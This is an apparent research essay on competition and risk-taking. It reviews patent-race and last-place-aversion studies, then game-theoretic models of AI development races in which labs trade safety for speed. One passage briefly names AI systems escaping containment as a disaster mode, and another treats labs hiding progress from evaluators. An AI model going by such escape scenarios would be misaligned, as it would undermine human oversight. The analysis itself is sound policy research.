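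Lack of money can also hold a firm back, even if its managers' thinking doesn't change. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) examined races for American drug patents between 1975 and 1999. Firms were more likely to win if they had more cash or their rivals had less. The study measured success, so we can't tell from it how much risk the poorer firms took.

### What firms have done

The best-known field study, Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), found that computer disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, as among firms that made drives for their own use. Lerner also controlled for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance, since a laggard might innovate less simply because it lacked funds.

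A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI like disk drives*, gives the usual explanation. A challenger that invents a better drive has more to gain than a leader that does, because the challenger can take customers from everyone else, while the leader mostly keeps customers it already has. This motive is different from having nothing to lose, and it doesn't require a bet that is unlikely to succeed.

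*An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) notes that Lerner measured innovation by the introduction of new products. New products from firms behind the leader are good evidence against the idea that all such firms give up, but they are poor evidence of gambling, because a laggard can release a series of modest improvements that are each almost certain to work.

Frequent innovation doesn't necessarily change who leads, either. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* covers disk drives from 1977 to 1997, through several product generations. Leaders in mature generations tended to stay in front. Small firms brought their own innovations to market when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but in mature generations they licensed them to others. A new generation may give laggards an opening that the old product no longer offers, as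 the second stage does in the 1983 model. The study measures who innovates and who brings the result to market, so it also doesn't show who takes more risk.

The evidence from mainframe computers depends on the measure used. According to Doraszelski's summary of a 1995 study by Tarun Khanna, makers of high-end computers that fell behind the technological frontier worked to catch up. Khanna and Iansiti (1997), in *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, used fieldwork at every mainframe manufacturer in the world to study the goals firms set for each stage of development. Firms with larger market shares set more aggressive targets, as did firms with more resources.

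The aggressiveness of a firm's targets is a better measure of risk than its number of new products, because a firm that aims higher is presumably more likely to miss. Khanna and Iansiti's result is therefore some evidence against the view that leaders play safe. But a rich firm can give a difficult project a large team and several fallback plans, so the result may be at least as predictable as that of a poor firm's easier project. Market share is also an imperfect guide to who is ahead in technology.

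Doraszelski cites a 1973 study of the chemical industry by Henry Grabowski and Nevins Baxter, in which firms raised their R&D budgets when rivals did. This shows that firms respond to each other, but the same pattern would appear whether leaders were answering challengers or laggards were chasing leaders.

More recently, Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that firms that narrowly won a race to patent the same idea did more follow-on research than firms that narrowly lost. The winners' later work also stayed closer to the original patent. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers helps to separate the effect of winning from the fact that better firms win more often. In a 2019 presentation of the study, Thompson and Kuhn reported that about 10% of patents involved a race, most often in computers and communications and least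 often in biotechnology.

This looks like the discouragement effect, but the loser may still have wanted to compete and moved to another subject only because the winner's patent excluded it. In a race without patents, a narrow loser might carry on. The study also measures later research output rather than risk, and a loser that switched fields could be taking more or less risk than the winner.

Unlike weightlifters, firms rarely disclose how risky their attempts are, so none of these studies observes risk directly. They do suggest that firms are often still willing to compete when the gap is moderate, while the models predict that they won't be if it is large enough. A reply to *Is AI like disk drives* similarly predicts that small differences in innovativeness will produce a neck-and-neck race and larger ones something like a monopoly, but adds that the cutoff is difficult to determine.

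## The case that people gamble to escape a low rank

In models of patent races and tournaments, competitors gamble or give up because of the prize for winning. People may also dislike a low rank for its own sake, and take risks to escape it even when their rank affects nothing else. If so, reducing the winner's prize would do little to stop those at the bottom from taking risks.

Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014), in *Last-place Aversion*, propose that people dislike the very bottom rank most of all. They write a person's satisfaction as

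u = γ·g(r) + (1 − γ)·f,

where r is the person's rank and f covers everything else they care about, such as money. In the strict version of the idea, g equals 0 for the person in last place and 1 for everyone else. The weight γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much this matters to them. In a group of six, moving up from fifth place to fourth adds nothing to g, while moving up from sixth to fifth adds all of it.

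Kuziemko and her co-authors suggest an evolutionary reason for this. In a monogamous society with about as many men as women, only those at the very bottom would fail to find a partner, so someone in the middle could drop a place and still find one. This explanation is speculative, but their experiments don't depend on it.

### A lottery in which rank pays nothing

Kuziemko and colleagues recruited 84 people at a Harvard Business School laboratory and divided them into fourteen groups of six. At the start of each round, a computer randomly handed out $1.75, $2.00, $2.25, $2.50, $2.75 and $3.00 within each group, and everyone could see who had what. Each player then chose between two options:

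- a sure gain of $0.13
- a 75% chance of gaining $0.50 and a 25% chance of losing $1.00

The gamble was worth 12.5 cents on average, almost the same as the other option. The computer reassigned the starting sums before each of the nine rounds. At the end, one randomly chosen player received their balance from one randomly chosen round. Overtaking someone therefore earned a player nothing beyond the money they had just won.

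The same gamble affected rank differently depending on where a player stood. Suppose everyone else takes the sure payment. A last-placed player who wins the gamble rises to $2.25 and passes the fifth-placed player, who has $2.13. A last-placed player who loses is poorer but still last. Players in second to fifth place drop to last if they lose, and the leader drops to fifth.

The experimenters tried not to provoke shame. Players sat in screened carrels, chose their own screen names and never met their opponents. The display showed the bottom player as sixth in a six-player game, without using the word "last".

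Economists normally expect the poorest player to gamble least, because people in laboratory studies tend to take fewer risks when they have less money. A Columbia Business School article about the research gives the example of someone who won't bet $5 on a coin toss because losing would halve their wealth, though a richer person might accept.

Players in last place instead chose the gamble 13.4 percentage points more often than those in first to fourth, while fifth-placed players behaved like those above them. Players chose the gamble 59% of the time overall, which works out at roughly 70% for last place and 57% for everyone else. Kuziemko attributed the difference to players being "so desperate to get out of last place".

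The gap seems to come from the last-place player's eagerness to gamble, rather than from caution among the others. Most of the others risked falling to last, which could have made them cautious. But the leader faced little danger of that and gambled about as often as the players in second to fifth place.

That player also had no rank to lose, which could encourage gambling even in someone with no special dislike of last place. When Kuziemko and colleagues adjusted for how the gamble would change each player's rank on average, the effect of being last shrank to 10.9 points. When they instead allowed for a steady rise in gambling from first place to last, the effect shrank to 10.4 points and was not statistically significant at the usual level. The basic estimate is also imprecise because there were so few players, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 points.

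### Second from last

A player in fifth place out of six has a different reason to gamble, which is to avoid being overtaken. The table shows this player's chance of finishing the round last if the top four take the sure payment.

| | Last-placed player takes the sure payment | Last-placed player gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth-placed player takes the sure payment | 0% | 75% |
| Fifth-placed player gambles | 25% | 19% |

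The fifth-placed player should gamble if the last-placed player does and play safe otherwise. The last-placed player should do the opposite of what the fifth-placed player does, so this is another game of matching pennies. If both cared only about avoiding last place, in equilibrium the last-placed player would gamble about 31% of the time, far less often than the fifth-placed player, who would gamble about 92% of the time.

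People in the first experiment apparently didn't reason this way, since those in fifth place gambled no more than the leaders. But each round reshuffled the ranks, so players had little time to get used to a threat from below. Kuziemko and colleagues ran a second version, with 72 new people, in which balances carried over from one round to the next. The stakes now depended on those balances. The sure payment was half the gap between last and fifth place, and a winning gamble paid the whole gap between last and fourth.

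This time the fifth-placed players gambled most. The shares below are approximate, calculated from the average rate of gambling in each version and the estimated differences between ranks.

| Rank | Ranks reshuffled each round | Balances carried over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First to fourth | 57% | 43% |
| Fifth | 56% | 61% |
| Last | 70% | 55% |

When balances carried over, the person directly above a player stayed the same from one round to the next 56% of the time, compared with 15% in the first version. Kuziemko and colleagues suspect that this familiarity and more noticeable feedback led players to think more strategically.

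Players also gambled about 18 percentage points less often when losing would have pushed their balance below zero, even though a $20 bonus ensured that nobody could owe money. Once the analysis accounts for this, the difference between fifth and last place disappears. The caution near zero resembles what March and Shapira described in people who focus on survival.

In a race between two competitors, the leader is one place above last. If both dread last place and the laggard can overtake with one lucky gamble, the leader has a reason to gamble too. But a leader might also copy its pursuer's gamble just to protect its chance of winning a prize, so an observer could not tell from the choice alone whether it cared about rank.

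### Giving money away, and attempts to repeat the result

Kuziemko and colleagues also tested the idea without any gambling. Six players received between $1 and $6, a dollar apart, and each had to give an extra $2 to someone else. All but the first and last chose between the person directly above them and the person directly below. Giving to the poorer person meant dropping a rank, because the $2 would put that person ahead of the giver. Players still gave to the poorer person about 75% of the time, but those second from last did so less than 60% of the time. In a survey of American workers, people earning up to a dollar above the minimum wage were less likely than others to support raising it, which would make sense if they disliked joining those at the bottom.

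Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, using plans they had published beforehand and enough participants to have at least a 90% chance of detecting each original effect. Eleven repeats succeeded and seven failed. The experiment on last-place aversion was among the failures, according to the *Last-Place Aversion* entry in FORRT's public database of replications. The entry doesn't distinguish between the lottery and the money-transfer game, so it's unclear whether the failure counts against the finding about gambling. A repeat failed if its result was not statistically significant in the original direction, which can happen even if a smaller effect exists.

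Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, repeated the money-transfer game in its original design and found no last-place aversion. They then kept each player's rank the same from round to round and compared transfers that would cost the giver a rank with similar transfers that would not. For example, a player might choose between letting the person below overtake them and letting that person only draw level. The giver's own money stayed the same either way.

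When ranks were fixed, players disliked last place much more than the rank just above it, a pattern called last-place aversion. Players at most ranks also disliked rank reversals, in which two people swap places.

Last-place aversion and aversion to rank reversals can look alike. A second-from-last player who refuses to help the person below may dread being last or may object to being overtaken. Someone in second place who refuses to help the person in third can only be objecting to being overtaken, since last place is far away. In a race, last-place aversion would put pressure mainly on those at the bottom, while aversion to rank reversals could make a front-runner take risks to hold off a challenger. This is an inference from Martinangeli and Windsteiger's experiment, a game about giving in which nobody had to choose a gamble.

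Their results suggest that people care more about rank when it lasts. A player who is last in one round and may be first in the next has little reason to mind, whereas companies and athletes usually keep roughly the same position for some time. However, players with fixed ranks also face the same decision repeatedly, so part of the change may come from understanding the game better. The evidence that people gamble to escape a low rank comes largely from Kuziemko and colleagues' own two lottery experiments, which involved 156 people in one laboratory.

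### The rival account from prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains why people gamble when they are behind, without assuming that they especially dislike being last. According to the theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and they feel each additional dollar gained or lost a little less than the one before.

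Suppose someone must choose between losing $50 for certain and tossing a coin to lose either $100 or nothing. Losing $100 feels less than twice as bad as losing $50, so many people prefer the coin toss. When the same amounts are gains, they tend to take the certain $50. People therefore seek risk when they see themselves as losing and avoid it when they see themselves as winning. They also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which discourages gambles that could turn a gain into a loss.

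Competitors who are behind and take the leader's score or the group average as their reference point will see their own position as a loss and may gamble to recover. Weightlifters may use their interim rank this way. The reference point can also be a competitor's own earlier position. Someone who has dropped from second place to fourth may gamble more than someone who has climbed from sixth to fourth.

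Kuziemko and colleagues tested two likely reference points in their first lottery. Being in the bottom half of the group raised gambling by 1.7 points, and having a lower rank than in the previous round raised it by 5.8, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Last-placed players still gambled 11 to 12.5 points more often after the analysis controlled for both.

The two theories also make different predictions about gambles that cannot change anyone's rank. Someone who wants only to leave last place has no reason to take such a gamble, but someone who feels they are losing money might. In the version with accumulating balances, the last-placed player sometimes fell so far behind that even a win would not catch a fifth-placed player who took the sure payment. In rounds when catching up was possible, the bottom two players gambled about 21 percentage points more often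 than the others. In the remaining rounds, the difference was only 5.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This favors rank over reference points, but not decisively. The rounds when the last-placed player couldn't catch up included only 264 choices, so the true difference in those rounds could be as large as 20 points. Players who were that far behind may also have differed in other ways from those who were still close.

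A cleaner test would change only whether anyone stands below a player. If someone with $1.75 is last of six, experimenters could add one poorer player and one richer player, keeping the group's average and median the same. If the person with $1.75 then gambles less, last place was the reason, but if they gamble just as much, the cause is more likely to be their distance from the average. Kuziemko and colleagues came close to this test in the money-transfer game, which they also ran with eight players. Players in fifth place were reluctant to help the person below them when there were six players but not when there were eight, so being just below the middle did not by itself make players reluctant.

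Even that test would not distinguish last-place aversion from prospect theory if people use rank itself as their reference point. Someone who regards any place above last as acceptable would treat only last place as a loss, so the two theories would predict nearly the same behavior. Both could be true, because last-place aversion describes which position people mind most, while prospect theory describes how they treat risk once they feel they have lost something.

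### Honors and deaths among fighter pilots

German fighter pilots in the Second World War risked their lives, whereas players in laboratory experiments risk a few dollars. The pilots' commanders kept monthly records of how many enemy aircraft each had shot down. An early version of *Killer Incentives*, by Ager, Bursztyn and Voth, used the records of more than 5,000 pilots to examine what happened when the armed forces' daily bulletin praised one of them by name. This rare honor left other pilots' own records unchanged but made those records look less impressive by comparison.

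The economists looked at the honored pilot's former squadron mates. Pilots who still fly together share the same aircraft, orders and stretch of front, so their results may improve together for reasons unrelated to rivalry. This is less likely among men who have since moved to different units.

After a former comrade received the honor, the best pilots shot down more aircraft and died no more often than before. Average pilots shot down only a few more but died at a significantly higher rate. Quartz's *German fighter pilots in WW II shot down more enemies* reported that when an ace was honored, the number of aircraft his fellow aces shot down rose by two-thirds, to three a month.

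*Killer Incentives*, the final version, which Ager and colleagues published in 2022 with Lukas Leucht as a fourth author, also found that both victories and deaths rose among former comrades. According to its abstract, the reaction was stronger among pilots who came from the same region as the honored man or had worked closely with him. Personal rivalry would produce that pattern, but general encouragement from good news would not obviously do so.

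The extra deaths show that average pilots exposed themselves to more danger, but not how they did so. They may have taken on fights that a cautious pilot would have avoided, which would be a change in tactics. Or they may have flown more often at the same risk per flight, which would be extra effort rather than a change in tactics. The best pilots' results look more like extra effort combined with enough skill to survive it.

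These pilots were also not at the bottom of a ranking. Aces reacted strongly even though they were near the top, which fits a dislike of being outdone by a rival better than a dislike of last place. A pilot who saw a former comrade publicly praised may also have taken more risks because he hoped to earn the same honor, which would be ordinary competition for a reward.

For a commander, the average pilots' response did more harm than good, since they gained few victories and more of them died. If people who run weaker organizations react to a rival's success in a similar way, the extra risks they take may do little to help them catch up. A strong competitor who is behind might gain much more from the same motivation.

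### From people to organizations

The people who run a company may have feelings about its rank. Those feelings are most likely to affect the company's decisions when one person can act without much opposition, such as a founder with a majority of the votes. In other companies, directors, lenders and senior staff can block a gamble that would do more for the chief executive's pride than for the company. But they can also encourage such a gamble if they take the company's rank as personally as the chief executive does.

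The lottery players were mostly in their twenties, and many were students. People who rise to lead a company or a ministry may react more strongly to a low rank because they are unusually competitive, or less strongly because they have learned to ignore short-term rankings. Company leaders may also feel a low position more sharply than the players did, because a company's rank is public and outsiders treat it as a sign of merit, while rank in the laboratory was private, random and temporary.

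It is also harder to say who is last. Kuziemko and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody is literally last in the American income distribution, and that their idea can explain political views only if people compare themselves with some narrower group. Similarly, the fifth-best developer of AI models is last among the top five but near the top of the whole industry. Unless researchers know which group a company's leaders compare it with, they can explain almost any behavior as last-place aversion after the fact.

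In business, low rank usually also means less money, which makes it harder to tell whether people gamble to escape the rank itself. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019) distinguish three reasons why relative performance matters in finance: pay, self-image and reputation. A fund manager near the bottom of a league table may gamble to win a bonus, to feel competent or to impress clients. Removing the bonus would weaken only the first motive, but impressing clients may also bring in money later. Disclosed pay contracts can show how much money a manager would gain from a higher rank, but no comparable record shows how much pride the manager would gain.

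The lottery players could lose only their own money, so a dislike of low rank may make the people running a trailing AI company more willing to bet its money on an unproven method but no more willing to skip safety tests and put other people at risk.

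## The case that the leader's caution matters most when the danger is shared

In most of the contests described so far, whoever takes a risk also bears the loss. When a disaster would hurt everyone, whose risks can cause it matters more than who is most willing to take risks. In several models of AI development, only the most advanced system can cause a disaster. In these models, a reckless laggard endangers no one directly, and the danger depends on how careful the leader is. The laggard still affects the danger indirectly, because the closer it is, the less care the leader can take without losing the lead.

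### How a close pursuer makes the leader careless

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, using the winner's s, and the losers' safety levels have no effect on that probability. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster at 0.

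Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, that point is small compared with the typical gap between two teams, which is about three points. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can beat almost any other by being less careful.

A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth es. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium these two effects cancel out, at a safety level that depends on what the teams know.

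Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth ε × es/μ, and costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

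s = μ/(en),

unless this is more than 1, in which case the teams take every precaution.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', weak teams cut more. Take two teams that both set their safety level at some fraction k of their capability, so that a team's score is (1 − k)x. A team with capability x beats its rival with probability x/μ, so a cut of ε costs it εx/μ. The cut also lets it beat rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own. This adds ε/((1 − k)μ) to its chance of winning, and each extra win is worth e × kx. The gain and the cost are equal when k = 1/(e + 1). With n teams, the same reasoning gives

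s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45, and a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.15. The weaker team is only a third as careful, but it loses with a score of 0.15 to 0.45 and never builds its AI. Because scores rise with capability, the more capable team wins every such race, so the only danger in this example is the stronger team's 55% chance of causing a disaster.

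If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must choose a level just below s − Δ, and its victory is then worth almost exactly s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. These are equal when

s = Δ/e.

At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by taking fewer precautions than the leader. If the leader were more careful, the runner-up would overtake it, and if it were less careful, it would accept extra danger without needing to do so to win. A leader ahead by at least e can take every precaution.

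With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time, while one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8 and causes a disaster 20% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the runner-up's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is the enmity, so with an enmity of 1 the runner-up takes no precautions. Every disaster comes from the leader's AI, even though the runner-up's plans are more reckless.

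The table applies the formulas to four races. It gives the probability of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

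In the first column, the stronger of the two teams has an average capability of two-thirds, and so an average safety level of one-third when capabilities are private. The average gap between the teams is also one-third, so the risk is the same when capabilities are public. Lower enmity reduces the danger. A larger μ does too, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase the danger because they bring the runner-up closer to the leader. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is one-sixth.

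In this model, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues describe the danger added by knowing more as an information hazard. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on the model's parameters. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is dangerous if its capability is low, which can happen only if every team is weak. When they know everyone's capabilities, the winner is dangerous if it has a close rival. If ability matters a great deal, close rivals are much more common than fields where every team is weak, so openness is riskier.

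Much of the danger arises because the teams choose at the same time. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so it causes a disaster 80% of the time and its average payoff is 0.2. If the leader could instead make a binding public commitment to full safety before the runner-up chose, the runner-up would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9, because it would have no reason to cut further. The risk of disaster would fall to about 10%, and the leader's payoff would rise to 0.45 even though it lost. This would not help a leader that saw defeat as no better than disaster, and few real teams could make such a commitment believable.

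### Enmity and luck

Sharing the winnings is one way to lower enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model: whoever wins donates a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes. The losers value those donations too, so the teams have less to fight over. If d is the teams' enmity towards the causes that receive the money, their effective enmity falls from e to

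e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If firms pledge half the profits and d is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32. Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most reason to join such a scheme when the race is most dangerous.

The case for concentrating on the leader also relies on the ablest team winning for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their version, a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

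1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how surely a small lead in performance turns into victory. If m is 10, a team that is 0.1 ahead in score wins 73% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better team always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

With an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is 1 divided by the product of m and its rival's chance of winning. If m is 10 and the gap in capability is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.29 and the laggard's is 0.15, and the laggard wins 35% of the time. The overall risk of disaster is 76%, slightly less than the 80% in the race without luck, because cutting safety no longer guarantees victory. But the laggard's AI now causes almost two-fifths of the disasters. The leader's caution still matters more, though by much less than without luck.

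### Pausing until the rival catches up

Teams that choose only once cannot slow down in response to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. The safety threshold is the point that safety research and public institutions have reached, which advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls.

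There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader goes above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. Going further above the threshold may raise the hazard and never lowers it. The follower's system does not add to the hazard. A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time until a disaster ends both firms' profits. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

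Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, which several heads of AI companies advocated in 2026, the follower races until it draws level. The leader may advance to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both move forward at the speed of safety. While the follower is behind, its racing is harmless and shortens the leader's wait.

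Which strategy can last depends on how the hazard compares with the growth in profits from racing. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so a hazard smaller than this is worth accepting for both. If the rival races whatever happens, the leader loses more by slowing down, because only its own progress slows, and its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α. Where the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, the calculation uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ as an example.

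| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

The unit of time in the example is arbitrary, so the size of the cutoffs is easier to judge from growth rates. If racing added 30 percentage points a year to the growth of both firms' profits, they would race even if the hazard implied a 25% chance of disaster in a year. These firms care only about profits, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their income. Firms that also cared about society's losses would be more willing to pace. Faster safety research would also make firms more willing to pace. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

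Between the cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. For each unit of its current profit rate, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Letting the follower catch up is worth 0.370 if both firms then pace, but 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing. If the leader treats this as a simple bet, letting the follower catch up is the better choice when the leader thinks the follower is more than about one-in-six likely to pace.

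### When the leader refuses to wait

Even a leader that trusts its rival may refuse to wait if its system is too far above the safety threshold. The system remains dangerous during a pause, so a long wait combines continued danger with no growth, and beyond a certain distance the leader does better to carry on.

A long lead can have the same effect. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, the equations in the example have the leader wait only when its lead is less than about 0.29. With a longer lead, the follower takes so long to catch up that the benefits of pacing together come too late. (Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however long its lead is.)

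Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite result, that a longer lead makes the leader more careful. Their race has a finishing line, so a team can use its lead to take precautions and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finishing line. Their leader earns extra profit for as long as it stays ahead, and it loses its lead by waiting. Armstrong and colleagues' model may be closer to the situation of a government trying to build a decisive weapon first, while Fudenberg and Koh's is closer to that of a company selling a new model every few months. A wider gap between companies might therefore not make the leader more cautious.

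Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag L, when it releases a system. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With α, β, g and the discount rate as in the example, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.6 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. A smaller danger gives the firms less reason to hold back, so a shorter lag is enough to tempt one of them to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress could shorten the lag.

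Openness therefore helps in this model, although it can increase the danger in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in that model choose once, at the same time, so they can learn only how close a rival is. Firms in a continuing race can also see whether a rival is holding back, and make their own restraint depend on it.

More openness does not always help, even in a continuing race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may keep going until disaster, and they certainly will if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can at first make things worse, because each firm waits for the other to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when news travels faster still.

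### One careful company among several

Restraint by one company achieves much less if every company can cause the disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

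The main calculation assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on this research, take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The duration and the risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the best common rule, the three laboratories would spend 0.06% of their computing power on the research, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. The table compares this with the outcome when only one laboratory holds back.

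| Careful laboratory's research share | Other laboratories' research share | Risk if one laboratory is careful | Risk if all three follow the same limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One laboratory that almost stops achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of this comes from removing the danger it creates itself. If its rivals didn't react, the risk would be about 61%, so their partial slowdown accounts for only about four percentage points. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how large the prize is compared with what a losing laboratory keeps.

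Restraint would also make the careful laboratory finish about four years after the others and cut its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in a hundred. The common rule would not set any laboratory back relative to the others.

No laboratory has much reason to adopt the limit on its own. Each considers only the danger to its own stake, which is a third of the total, and also counts the ground it would lose to its rivals. It would therefore delay another month only if doing so removed 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires. If the racing risk is set at 25% instead of 75%, the figure falls to about 7 times, so the pressure to race is weaker but still strong.

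The laboratories in Gan's model are equals, so the result is not direct evidence about what a leader could achieve. But it shows that the effect of one laboratory's caution depends heavily on where the danger comes from. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that keeps to the safety threshold removes all the danger as long as it stays ahead, whereas in Gan's model two-thirds of the danger comes from laboratories that the careful one cannot control.

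### Is a laggard's system harmless?

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger behaves as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown level. If the leader has already passed a level safely, a follower that reaches it later adds no danger. That conclusion holds only if the danger depends on capability alone. The leader may have passed that level safely because it spent months testing its system, and a follower that skips the tests may cause a disaster at the same level.

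The safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar weakness. Both firms share it, which assumes that the follower has the knowledge that protects the leader and uses it. This assumption fails if the leader keeps its safety methods secret or the follower finds them too expensive.

Some accidents have little to do with a competitor's rank. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people in the city. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the leak as an example of the risks of weapons development. It would have been just as deadly whether the Soviet programme was ahead of its rivals or behind them.

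The number of laggards also matters. Suppose the leader's system has a 2% hazard a year and four laggards' systems have 1% each. The laggards then account for two-thirds of the total hazard, and a leader that halved its own would reduce the total by only a sixth. Models in which the laggard can also cause the disaster, such as the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, allow for this kind of danger.

A laggard that is harmless while behind may still overtake the leader. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each either pause their work on superintelligent AI or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and do not fear a catastrophe enough, and both pause when they fear it enough. In between, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because the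 pause gives it a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this pattern "Subversion". If the laggard succeeds, the state that took fewer precautions has the most advanced system.

The assumption that only the leader is dangerous is most plausible for disasters that require an ability no earlier system had, such as escaping everyone's attempts to contain it, and least plausible for harms that existing systems can cause. For example, a laggard that releases a year-old capability without safeguards could help someone make a weapon, however careful the leader has been.

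## The case that a capable laggard is the most dangerous

If a laggard's own technology can cause a disaster, its choices affect the risk directly, as well as through the pressure they put on the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cut a corner, because the judges might catch them and they could win honestly. Runners who are far behind have accepted defeat. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating.

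### When a laggard cuts corners

In the paper's model, two states compete to be first to use a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and at the end of every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. In each period, a state below level 3 chooses between these options:

- waiting
- using the most capable version that its knowledge allows
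- using a less capable version that it understands better, which is possible only from level 2

An attempt may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, the race continues. Once a state reaches level 3, it has mastered the technology and the race ends safely. If both states act in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random.

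The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity. A disaster gives both states −1. Because e is below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Three probabilities matter:

- D is the chance that a state's most capable version causes a disaster.
- d is the smaller chance of disaster when a level-2 state uses a level-1 version.
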